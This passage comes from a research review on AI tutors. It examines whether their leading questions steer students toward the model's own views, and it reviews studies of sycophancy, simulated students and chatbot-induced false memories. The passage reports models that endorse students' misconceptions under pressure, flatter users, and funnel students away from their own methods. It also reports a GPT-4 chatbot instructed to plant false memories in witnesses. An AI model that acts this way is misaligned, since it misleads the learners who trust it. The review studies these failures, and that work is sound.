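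GPT-OSS's actual scores were 0.34 and 0.53. A tutor that ignored the student could have produced nearly the same scores, but this doesn't prove that GPT-OSS did so, since its second replies may have contained a different mix of advice. A fairer test would compare only sessions where the student's method differs from the one the model usually suggests for that problem.

### The Two Sum dialogue

Cen and Sonkar print one full session, in which Llama tutors a student on Two Sum. Llama's first question is which data structure could store the numbers as the student goes through the list, so that the student can quickly look up the partner each number needs. This question already describes a hash map without naming it.

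The student suggests a brute-force approach, comparing each number with the later ones. Llama's reply describes this as a good start that repeats many comparisons. Its guiding question is whether the student could store the numbers seen so far and check for the needed partner in constant time. The student still submits a correct brute-force solution. Llama's next reply confirms that the solution works but again points out the repeated comparisons. Its next question is how a data structure with constant-time lookups could make the solution faster.

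Llama generated essentially the same question three times. This is funnelling in Wood's sense, since the procedure was fixed before the student had said anything about the problem. Llama also generated objections to the student's idea, but the idea had little effect on its questions.

However, the hash map is faster, and a student preparing for a job interview probably wants to learn it. Many good human teachers would also have steered her toward it, though they might have disagreed about when. Cen and Sonkar cite research in which students learned more by comparing several methods, and other research in which struggling students found several methods overwhelming. They think the tutor should help the student finish her own solution before introducing a better one. By this standard, Llama's second reply failed and its third succeeded, although the two replies are almost interchangeable.

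The simulated student in MUSE doesn't learn, so the sessions can't show whether the early redirection harmed learning. When the student's idea is mistaken, it is even less clear that the tutor should stay with the student's method. Low support scores therefore show that the tutors often had a different method in mind, but not that they taught badly.

### After the student has finished

The second measure, the Post-Solution Transition Score, is based on the tutor's third reply. A reply scores 1 if it leads toward a faster method than the one the student just used, −1 if it leads toward a slower one, and 0 if it stays with the same method or gives general advice. The final score is the average over all sessions.

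All four tutors scored above 0 but well below 1 in every condition. The lowest score was 0.09, for Qwen when it had first asked a student with a sound idea for her approach. The highest was 0.58, for Llama after a direct opening with a student who had a sound idea. Qwen supported students' methods most often and was the least likely to show them a better one afterwards. In the condition where it scored 0.09, the tutors led students toward a slower method about 6 or 7% of the time, so about one in six of Qwen's replies led to a faster one.

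An average near zero can also hide many replies that led to faster or slower methods. After direct openings with a sound idea, Gemma scored 0.22. Since 25.6% of its replies led to a slower method, about 48% must have led to a faster one, and only about a quarter stayed with the student's method or gave general advice. Gemma may have been returning to the method it favored at the start, which the student was scripted to avoid. This would be a clear case of drift toward the prior, but Cen and Sonkar don't report how often the final suggestion matched the opening one.

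All of these numbers depend on GPT-OSS, which was one of the four tutors, wrote the students' ideas and classified every reply. Cen and Sonkar report no comparison with human raters, who also find such classifications hard, as Alic and colleagues' raters did with questions from mathematics lessons. GPT-OSS's classifications don't seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest support score of the four tutors when a student with a sound idea followed a direct opening. It could still have misclassified all the tutors' replies in the same way, for instance by treating a question about running time as a hint at the hash map when the question was only meant to make the student think.

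### Training a tutor to follow the student

Cen and Sonkar then tried to train a more responsive tutor. They had GPT-OSS write about 640 dialogues in which the tutor asks for the student's approach, helps with that approach, and suggests a faster method only once the student has finished. In the Two Sum example, the tutor responds to the brute-force idea by asking how the student will arrange the loops so that no number is paired with itself. After the student finishes, the tutor asks what would happen if the list were sorted first.

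They fine-tuned Gemma on these dialogues and tested it on 30 problems not in the training set, repeating the process with three random splits. Support for sound ideas rose from 0.51 to 0.61 and support for mistaken ideas from 0.42 to 0.60. With so few test problems, the smaller gain could be due to chance. The tutor still failed to support the student in about 40% of sessions, although every training example had built on the student's method.

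The training had a larger effect on what happened after the student finished. Gemma's transition score for students with sound ideas rose from 0.34 to 0.57. The score reached 0.94 when Gemma's instructions also included the three solutions during both training and testing. The untrained tutor may have stayed with a finished solution partly because it failed to find a better one.

GPT-OSS both wrote the training dialogues and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from Gemma learning to write replies that GPT-OSS rates as supportive. The training also gave Gemma a new preference, chosen by the researchers, for the fastest program, but programmers often prefer a slower program that is easier to read. A list of solutions that included considerations such as readability would resemble the lists of questions that Koralus wants communities of experts to write.

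### Tutors with a reference solution

The instructions for the four tutors in MUSE contained no solution, and the tutor prompt in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* doesn't contain one either. Under that prompt, the model should classify each student reply as correct, incorrect or confused. After an incorrect reply, it should make the next question easier or take a more teacher-led approach. If nobody has supplied the answer, the model judges replies against its own, so a student who disagrees with it gets more leading questions.

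Many other systems give the tutor a reference solution, so the designer chooses the answer the tutor guides the student toward. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) trains a tutor that sees a full worked solution from the start. The tutor chooses among six kinds of help, including a hint, a worked example of a similar problem, and a request that the student explain her reasoning. At each point in the training dialogues, the researchers generated one reply of each kind and had a simulated student attempt the problem ten times after each reply. They trained the tutor on the reply that led to the most correct answers.

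This training rewards help that works immediately, which puts open questions at a disadvantage. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the simulated students answered 4.3% of the problems correctly at the start. A tutor that always gave worked examples raised this to 66.4% within five turns, while one that always asked students to explain their reasoning raised it only to 7.3%. The trained tutor reached 72.7%, and it began with a worked example 80.5% of the time. Explaining their reasoning might help real students in ways that a test five turns later doesn't detect, and it would at least tell the tutor what they think.

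Ambati and colleagues also trained tutors that saw the problem and solution but nothing the student wrote. On GSM8K, this lowered the final score to 50.6%. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the tutor that saw none of the dialogue scored slightly higher than the one that saw all of it (66.7% against 63.9%). A tutor can therefore bring simulated students to the right answer without seeing any of their reasoning.

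A designer can also determine the course of the tutor's questioning. In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) had a model write a teaching plan from the correct version of a faulty program. The plans used in training contain three to eight objectives, which the student may meet in any order. The session ends only when she has demonstrated all of them and her program passes its tests. If she repairs the program in a way the plan doesn't cover, the tutor has to keep questioning her. Many teaching plans could fit the same correct program, so the model's prior can still influence what the student has to show she understands.

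Some systems come close to making funnelling the goal. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) evaluates a science tutor by whether a simulated child states a target concept that the tutor has avoided naming. This addresses a real problem, because every untrained model in the study revealed core scientific terms in over 96% of its opening replies to questions from a live learning platform. But a child could understand why a ship floats without ever saying "buoyancy". *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives the tutor a private solution and trains it to keep asking questions when students press for the answer.

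Having a correct reference solution keeps the tutor from leading a student to the tutor's own wrong guess, but nobody can supply such a solution for the minimum wage debate.

### Simulated students who already know the answer

MUSE uses a scripted student, so it can't show whether the tutor's questions change a learner's view. A natural next step would be to let a language model play the student without a script and see whether it adopts the tutor's view, but *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives a strong reason not to trust the result.

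Researchers told models to play a student who had given a wrong answer to a mathematics problem because of a known misconception, such as always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The student then received feedback that addressed this misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, or only a notice that the answer was wrong. A real student with a firm misconception should correct herself mostly after feedback that addresses it.

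The models corrected themselves after almost any feedback. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 91% of the time after feedback on the right misconception, 89% after feedback on the wrong one, and 73% when told only that it was wrong. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 94%, 93% and 92%. The Selective Flip Score, which Do and colleagues define as the first rate minus the average of the other two, is 0.10 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. They conclude that the models drop the role at any sign of correction and solve the problem again from their own knowledge.

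A simulated student that stops playing its role would ruin a simple test of drift toward the tutor's views. Suppose a model tutors a copy of itself about the minimum wage, and the copy is instructed to start out 30% confident that raising it eliminates many jobs. After ten minutes, the copy's stated confidence is 60%. The tutor's questions may have raised its confidence, or the copy may have dropped the role and given the answer it would give without it, which is also the tutor's answer. Using a student model from another company wouldn't fully solve this, since Zhou and colleagues found that models from different companies give the same answers even when those answers are invented.

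Training can make simulated students more selective. Do and colleagues raised the score by up to 0.56, and Ambati and colleagues keep a separate record of what their student knows, and its replies must follow that record. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trained a small model to respond to guidance as a student should, including guidance by questions alone. In one chess example, the tutor asks the student to compare a pawn move with "a forcing queen move that gives check from the queenside", without naming the square. The trained student found the intended move, but a much larger model that was only prompted did not. Such a student is useful for training tutors, but it would be a poor guide to how easily people follow leading questions, because its developers trained it to follow them.

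*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated user against 705 sessions in which people talked to AI assistants. The sessions covered competition mathematics and more open-ended professional questions, and some of the assistants taught Socratically. When one assistant did clearly better than another with people, it also did better with the simulated user 73 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

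The simulated user's knowledge is a network of concepts taken from a reference answer. The user can go from being unaware of a concept to knowing it well, but never backwards. This design makes sense for measuring how much someone learns, but it can't represent a person who understands an argument about the minimum wage and rejects it, or who changes her mind and is worse off for it.

### Questions without a set answer

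Researchers have also simulated tutoring on open-ended questions. In an early example, *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, now long obsolete, on 600 questions from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The fine-tuned model then had 20 conversations with a simulated learner on each of five essay topics from the International Baccalaureate's Theory of Knowledge course, including whether replicability is necessary in the production of knowledge.

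The tutor's questions in the sample dialogue resemble those of a debating forum. The tutor first asks how the learner can tell whether new information is really new or a copy of something old, apparently confusing replicating a result with copying an idea. The learner says that replicability is necessary. The tutor replies that the learner is assuming a lot, and asks whether humans can produce novel knowledge at all. The learner agrees that it has made assumptions, and from then on they discuss novelty instead of the question the learner had asked for help with.

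Favero and colleagues report that the Socratic tutor did significantly better than two other chatbots. The comparison favored the tutor, because they instructed one chatbot to respond without helping the learner and the other to produce random text. They scored most of the results by comparing the learner's replies with a summary of the points an answer should contain. Even the open question about replicability had a preferred answer, since its summary says that replicability is crucial. A learner who argued that historians produce knowledge about events nobody can repeat would probably have scored lower.

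The study can't show whether the tutor changed the learner's opinion either. The researchers found that conversations became more coherent when they removed the earlier dialogue from the learner's instructions. But without it, the learner had no record of its earlier replies, and so no continuing opinion that the tutor could change.

In *When Models Choose the Question*, Hong and Yoon (2026) removed the tutor and let a group of models decide what to discuss. Their procedure comes from Philosophy for Children, a teaching method in which pupils read a story and choose their own questions about it. The story was *Nous*, a novel by the method's founder, Matthew Lipman, about an intelligent giraffe who wonders how she should live. In each of 576 simulated discussions, every participant proposed a question about a chapter. After the group talked, each participant proposed a reworded question, and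 they voted for one. They then chose a conclusion in the same way.

The questions became narrower as the models talked. The share that offered two explicit alternatives rose by 45.4 percentage points between the first proposals and the reworded ones, and 69.1% of the winning questions had this form. By Alic and colleagues' test, an either/or question is close to funnelling, since most replies will pick one of the two options. But the experiment's design may have encouraged such questions, because all but one of the participants had instructions to lean toward an extreme, such as cowardice or rashness, and a question that sums up an argument between two extremes will naturally have two sides.

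Hong and Yoon also examined which parts of the story the models discussed. They divided three of the chapters into passages that state a philosophical issue outright, passages in which characters explore one together, and passages that leave the meaning open. Another model matched each contribution to the passages closest to it. The passages that state an issue outright received the most attention in 164 of 192 discussions and accounted for 65% of all matches. Hong and Yoon attribute this narrow focus to the text, not to the models' training data. A tutor may respond to a textbook extract in the same way, so the material a teacher gives it could influence its questions more than its training data does.

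One participant in each discussion had no instructions about its values, so it was the closest to the model's default voice. It wrote only 17% of the winning questions but 46% of the winning conclusions. If all participants had been equally successful, it would have written about 29% of each. This participant therefore had much more influence on what the groups concluded than on what they discussed, perhaps because it often combined the other participants' views.

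None of these simulations measures drift on a contested question. A researcher could adapt MUSE to measure part of this drift by replacing the three programming methods with three considerations about the minimum wage, such as the number of jobs, the power of large employers and the effect on prices. Each scripted student would raise one consideration, and the researcher would record whether the tutor stayed with it.

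The researcher would also estimate each model's prior on whether a higher minimum wage eliminates jobs. If the models whose answer is usually yes also generate more questions about employers' costs, whatever the student has said, that would be direct evidence that a tutor's prior influences its questions on a contested subject. Researchers need human students to find out whether the questions change anyone's mind.

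## Tests of tutors that give way to the student

The tutors in MUSE often led students away from the students' own sound methods. In other tests, models instead give up a correct answer because the student mentioned a wrong one. If tutors usually gave way like this, their priors would have little influence on a student who already had an opinion.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

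Much of post-training relies on people comparing two replies to the same request and marking the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the preference model. If people sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them, the language model learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and preference models do sometimes prefer sycophantic replies to truthful ones.

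OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable", and the company withdrew it the following week. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a later post, *expanding on sycophancy*, the company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its admission that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". A thumbs-up records only whether a user liked a reply at the time, so a student may well give one to a tutor that calls her wrong answer right, and not discover the mistake until an exam.

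### When a student mentions an answer

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how much a student's passing remark changes a model's answer. The questions came from MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In the control condition, the model saw only the question and its four options. In two others, the student first asked "Is it…?" about either the right answer or a wrong one. In the last two, the student said she was thinking it was one of two options. One of these conditions included the right answer, and in the other both options were wrong. Five OpenAI models answered every question under every condition with a single letter and no explanation.

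GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, got 68% right in the control condition. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when she mentioned only wrong ones, a difference of about 30 points. For the much larger GPT-4o, the difference was about 8 points. But GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than GPT-4o, though it is newer and was equally accurate in the control condition.

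Arvin also found that GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer to an option the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions, and GPT-4o did so on 4.4%. The models changed to an option the student had not mentioned on 1.7 to 2.8% of questions, depending on the model, so most of the changes followed the student's suggestion.

A model can reasonably raise the probability it gives to a student's answer somewhat, because students are right more often than chance. For one question, Arvin reports the probabilities that GPT-4.1 nano gave to each option. Without a remark from the student, it gave 63.7% to the right answer, B, and 20.7% to C. When the student asked about C, it gave 98.9% to C and 1% to B. If a student who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options, Bayes's rule justifies such a large change only for a student who is right about 99% of the time and so has little need of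 a tutor.

The remarks had much less effect on options to which GPT-4.1 nano already assigned a probability near 0 or 1. Arvin suggests that this may be why more capable models are harder to sway, since they are better at identifying implausible answers.

Size had the opposite effect in an older experiment. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that larger versions of PaLM, a Google model, agreed with users more on questions with no correct answer, such as those about politics. A larger model may have firmer knowledge of facts without a firmer basis for an opinion. If so, a student could sway a tutor more easily on the minimum wage than on algebra, but neither experiment compares the two kinds of question in the same models.

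### When a student insists

Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark, EduFrameTrap, tests what happens when students argue with the tutor, which Arvin's students never do. Each dialogue starts with a student stating a misconception in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics or computer science. Her tone may be tentative ("Maybe I'm wrong, but I think…"), neutral or confident. After the tutor replies, the student puts pressure on it by appealing to her notes, pleading for reassurance or bringing up an advanced idea that seems to support her. Only the tutor's second reply is scored. The test set contains 252 misconceptions, each in nine versions.

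For example, a student says that the solution of x² = 9 is x = 3, because √9 is 3. GPT-5.2 replies that she needs all the numbers whose square is 9. The student then says that complex analysis allows choosing a single branch of the square root, and GPT-5.2 agrees that x = 3 is the correct solution in that context. This answer is still wrong, because the square of −3 is 9 in complex analysis too.

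GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14% of dialogues, but to different kinds of pressure.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced idea out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| "My notes say…" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |

These rates depend heavily on who judges the replies. The two tutors were also the judges. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies, while Claude found it in 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disagreements themselves and decided that 520 of the replies were sycophantic. They also found 10 more sycophantic replies among 98 that both judges had passed. If both judges missed sycophancy at this rate throughout the test, the true figure would be about 23% instead of 14%, though 98 replies are too few for a precise estimate.

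Kasneci and Kasneci argue that these failures are a safety problem. Students trust tutors and rarely check what tutors tell them, and correcting a misconception usually requires confronting it. A tutor that gives way therefore confirms the error when the student needs it corrected. A capable model may make this worse, because it can produce a fluent justification for the wrong answer.

They consider objections that a discouraged student may need gentler treatment and that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions. They answer that their test allows for warmth, caution and deference, and counts a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or blurs the misconception. They acknowledge that they haven't shown any lasting harm to learners. The test also doesn't examine the tutor's questions. A Socratic tutor could give way without endorsing the misconception, by asking a next question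 that assumes it is true.

### Conversation history and memory

Most sycophancy tests use short conversations with an invented user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, based on ten Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

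Without any history, between 30% and 73% of replies were sycophantic, depending on the model. The researchers then added either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that another prompt had extracted from that history. With a memory profile, the rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. The full history had a smaller effect on these three models, at 12 points or less. For Llama 4 Scout, the rate rose by 25 points with the history but did not change significantly with the profile. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

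The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may account for part of its effect. Knowledge of the student can't explain the whole increase, because unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about her also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

In a second test, two of the models explained policies on ten political topics, including taxes and immigration, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But when the model had correctly guessed the student's politics from the history, the match was up to half a point closer on a four-point scale.

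Jain and colleagues did not test tutoring, but many tutoring products could use the same kind of memory. Memory would let a tutor build on evidence from earlier conversations, but the tutor might also learn from it which conclusions the student wants to hear. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may defer to feedback without realizing that it depends on their own earlier answers. Such a student would mistake the tutor's repetition of her own opinion for an independent judgment.

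### When the tutor prevails and when the student does

A tutor can give a student's answer too much weight or too little. Suppose a tutor gives answer A a probability of 80% on a yes/no question, and a student who is right 60% of the time says the answer is B. By Bayes's rule, the tutor should lower A to 73% and keep its answer. If it treated her as right 90% of the time, it would lower A to 31% and switch, which would be sycophancy. If it ignored students, it would stay at 80% even with one who really was right 90% of the time, when it should switch. A change of answer isn't always a fault, since a tutor that started at 55% should switch even for the first student.

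Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that current models give different sources different weights. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer most often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party.

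Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This barely changed how often the models followed the user's claim, so they were probably not adjusting their answers to suit the reader. Training on approval could still have taught them to give users' claims too much weight in general.

The student's behaviour also differs from test to test. Arvin's student names an answer, which the model can only accept or reject. The student in MUSE proposes a valid method, so the tutor can praise it and still ask about another, as Llama did with Two Sum. Agreeable wording doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, began 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

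A student who states a conclusion may therefore pull a tutor toward her view, while one who offers only a method, or has no view yet, is more exposed to the tutor's prior. This is an inference from experiments that used different models, subjects and instructions. MUSE's tutors were instructed to lead the student with a question, and Arvin's models to answer with a letter.

In Kasneci and Kasneci's test, the student's confidence made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave way to pleas or appeals to notes. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to advanced ideas 27% of the time when the student had begun tentatively and 14% of the time when she had begun confidently. The student was wrong in the tests of both models. When a student is unsure but right, the danger is that the tutor will disregard her answer.

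### Whether a less sycophantic tutor holds more firmly to its prior

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way to reduce sycophancy by training a model directly toward its prior. The training uses pairs of prompts, one with a plain question and one in which the user also says she prefers a wrong answer. The model learns to answer the second prompt as it answered the first. This works well when its first answer was right, but when that answer was wrong, the training would teach the model to repeat its mistake regardless of what the student prefers.

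*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this kind of overcorrection with 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. The user then gave the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted the correction only 27.4 to 46.7% of the time. Llama 2, an older model, accepted it 75.2% of the time when prompted to reason step by step, but this prompting did little to reduce sycophancy.

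A tutor could reasonably discount a hesitant suggestion, so a fairer test gives the model evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in two situations. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own view. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, before any training against sycophancy.

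| Model | Abandoned a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user presented the note as her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 abandoned right answers far less often than the other three models, and was only somewhat less willing to correct wrong ones. So a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. But all four models gave the same evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion. This would disadvantage a student who has read a good study of the minimum wage and explains it in her own words.

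Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep their right answers under pressure. Qwen3 gave way more often after this training. The other three models gave way less often on all four sets of questions, but each became worse at using evidence on three of the sets. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 54 points less often after a reference note. On another set, about obscure people and works, it improved in both respects. Training the models both to keep right answers and to use evidence helped, but some trade-off remained in every model.

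Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer and larger models. They compared how often each model adopted a claim when it came from the user and when it came from a reliable source. Some of the claims were wrong, and others would have corrected the model's mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also rejected most of the source's claims, which included both corrections and errors.

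Shapira and colleagues point out that a model may resist all claims because it is more certain of its first answer. To rule this out, they also compared each model with and without an instruction against sycophancy. The instruction mentioned only the user, but it reduced the influence of reliable sources as well as the user's. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four large models).

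These studies measure sycophancy and resistance to evidence in the same model, but none has the model guide a student by asking questions. Cen and Sonkar measured guidance but not sycophancy. The results therefore don't directly show whether a less sycophantic tutor would ask more questions that lead to its own default answer. It plausibly would, since a tutor that gives a student's disagreement less weight is more likely to treat it as an error to correct with leading questions. A researcher could test this by running MUSE on the same model before and after training it to be less sycophantic.

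Lee's experiments suggest that part of the trade-off comes from making models answer too quickly. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. The user's reply contained no evidence, but it prompted the model to check its work.

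Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3 4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. OLMo-2 7B had a threshold of 74% on a set of school science questions and an initial accuracy of 77%, so the challenge slightly lowered its score, though by an amount that could be chance. A student's doubts are thus most useful in subjects where the tutor is often wrong.

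## Experiments on people questioned by a chatbot

A tutor's questions can mislead a learner only if they change what she believes, and only experiments on people can show whether they do. Psychologists have long known that the wording of a question can change what someone reports. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates depended on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

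In most of the newer experiments with chatbots, researchers instructed the model to persuade or mislead people. These experiments can show how much a model can influence people. Researchers have to test a model with its default behavior to find out which way it leads people without such instructions.

### False memories of a robbery

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 200 people watch a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After a game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes/no questions about the video, five of which were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Someone can answer yes or no about the camera without considering whether there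 was a car.

Fifty people answered the questions in an online form, and another fifty typed their answers to a scripted chatbot, which went on to the next question without comment. Fifty more got the same questions from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The remaining fifty, the control group, had no interview. Everyone then rated how sure they were that they had seen various things, including the robbers arriving by car. Each of five false details counted as a false memory if a person's rating was on the "yes" side. The table shows the average number of false memories per person.

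| Interview | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4's comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The control group reported 10.8% of the false details although nobody had suggested them, so that much is guessing or ordinary error. The misleading questions in the online form added another 10.8 percentage points. Having a scripted chatbot ask them added 5.2 more, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. GPT-4's comments added a further 9.6, which was statistically significant (p = 0.04). So 16 of the 25.6 points between the control group and the GPT-4 group appeared without any feedback on people's answers.

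Chan and colleagues deliberately made the feedback misleading by instructing GPT-4 to treat the false answers as consistent with the evidence. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. Another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

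Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, but GPT-4 was following their instructions, so its replies aren't evidence of a tendency to agree with people. Its prior didn't influence the questions either, because the researchers wrote them all. The experiment therefore tests only whether people go along with misleading questions and end up further from what the video shows, as many did.

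A week later, the difference between the GPT-4 group and the control group had narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4, and it was the only difference between groups that was still significant. It narrowed because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled, while the GPT-4 group's had hardly changed. The control group's false memories may have increased because its members had been asked about a car and a tattoo in the first memory test. People in the GPT-4 group also remained more confident in their false memories than people in the control group.

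A Socratic tutor usually comments on answers as well as asking questions, so the GPT-4 condition resembles tutoring more closely than the online form does. If a tutor's own answer is wrong and it praises each step toward that answer, the effects of its questions and its feedback should combine. But a student can often check a claim about algebra, whereas the witnesses could not watch the video again. A closer parallel would be an economics tutor that asks, "Why did so many cafés close after the minimum wage went up?", because the student may explain the closures well without asking whether there were any.

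### Explanations framed as questions

Questions from an AI can also improve people's judgement. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They compared judgements under three conditions: no help, an AI's explanation, and a question that their system made from the information behind such an explanation.

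Suppose the statement is that minimum wages destroy jobs because one café laid off its staff after an increase. The explanation might be that one case can't support a general claim. The question might be, "If one café laid off its staff, does it follow that others will?" People recognized logically flawed statements better with questions than with explanations or no help, even though the explanations came from a system that was always correct.

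The questions influenced people's answers in both experiments, but in Danry and colleagues' study they came from information about real flaws, while in the robbery experiment the researchers had put a falsehood into each of the five critical questions. Someone asked whether a conclusion follows can check by rereading the statement and can answer no, as the slave boy could count the half-squares in Socrates's drawing. A witness asked about the robbers' car has nothing to reread, and neither yes nor no would correct the question's false premise.

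The results suggest that questions help when the questioner is right and the learner can check. They don't show what happens when a system asks sensible-looking questions about a flaw that isn't there, as a tutor with a wrong prior would. Danry and colleagues' experiment could be extended to test this by adding a condition in which the system is sometimes mistaken.

The improvement was also specifically in spotting flawed statements. Asking whether a conclusion follows may make people suspicious of any argument, and suspicion alone would help them reject bad arguments but also make them reject some good ones. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before deciding. That is sensible when an argument is doubtful, but could become a nuisance if people did the same with sound arguments. Microsoft's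 *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique as a way to make people rely less on AI output, and warns that such measures can backfire.

### Asking compared with telling

An AI that gives people facts seems to change their opinions more than one that starts by drawing out their views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk with one of 19 models. The researchers told every model to persuade the person of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

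The researchers randomly assigned one of eight sets of instructions to each conversation. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points toward the assigned position, compared with a control group. Models instructed to present facts and evidence moved people 10.60 points, the most of any strategy.

The strategy closest to Socratic tutoring was deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning in which the canvasser draws out a person's views at length before arguing. Models instructed to use it persuaded people significantly less than models given the basic instruction.

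The number of checkable claims in the conversations may explain this. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Conversations averaged only seven turns, so a model that used its early turns for eliciting the person's views had fewer left for making claims. Information about those views may not have helped much either. In other parts of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, and this added only 0.43 points on average.

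A tutor that only asks questions will therefore probably shift a student's views less in ten minutes than one that argues. Deep canvassing is an imperfect comparison, though, because the model eventually argues. Leading questions, like the one about the café's staff, can also contain claims.

The more persuasive conversations were often less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A tutor that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to state something false, but its questions can still presuppose something false, as the question about the robbers' car did. Someone who checks only the tutor's statements could miss this.

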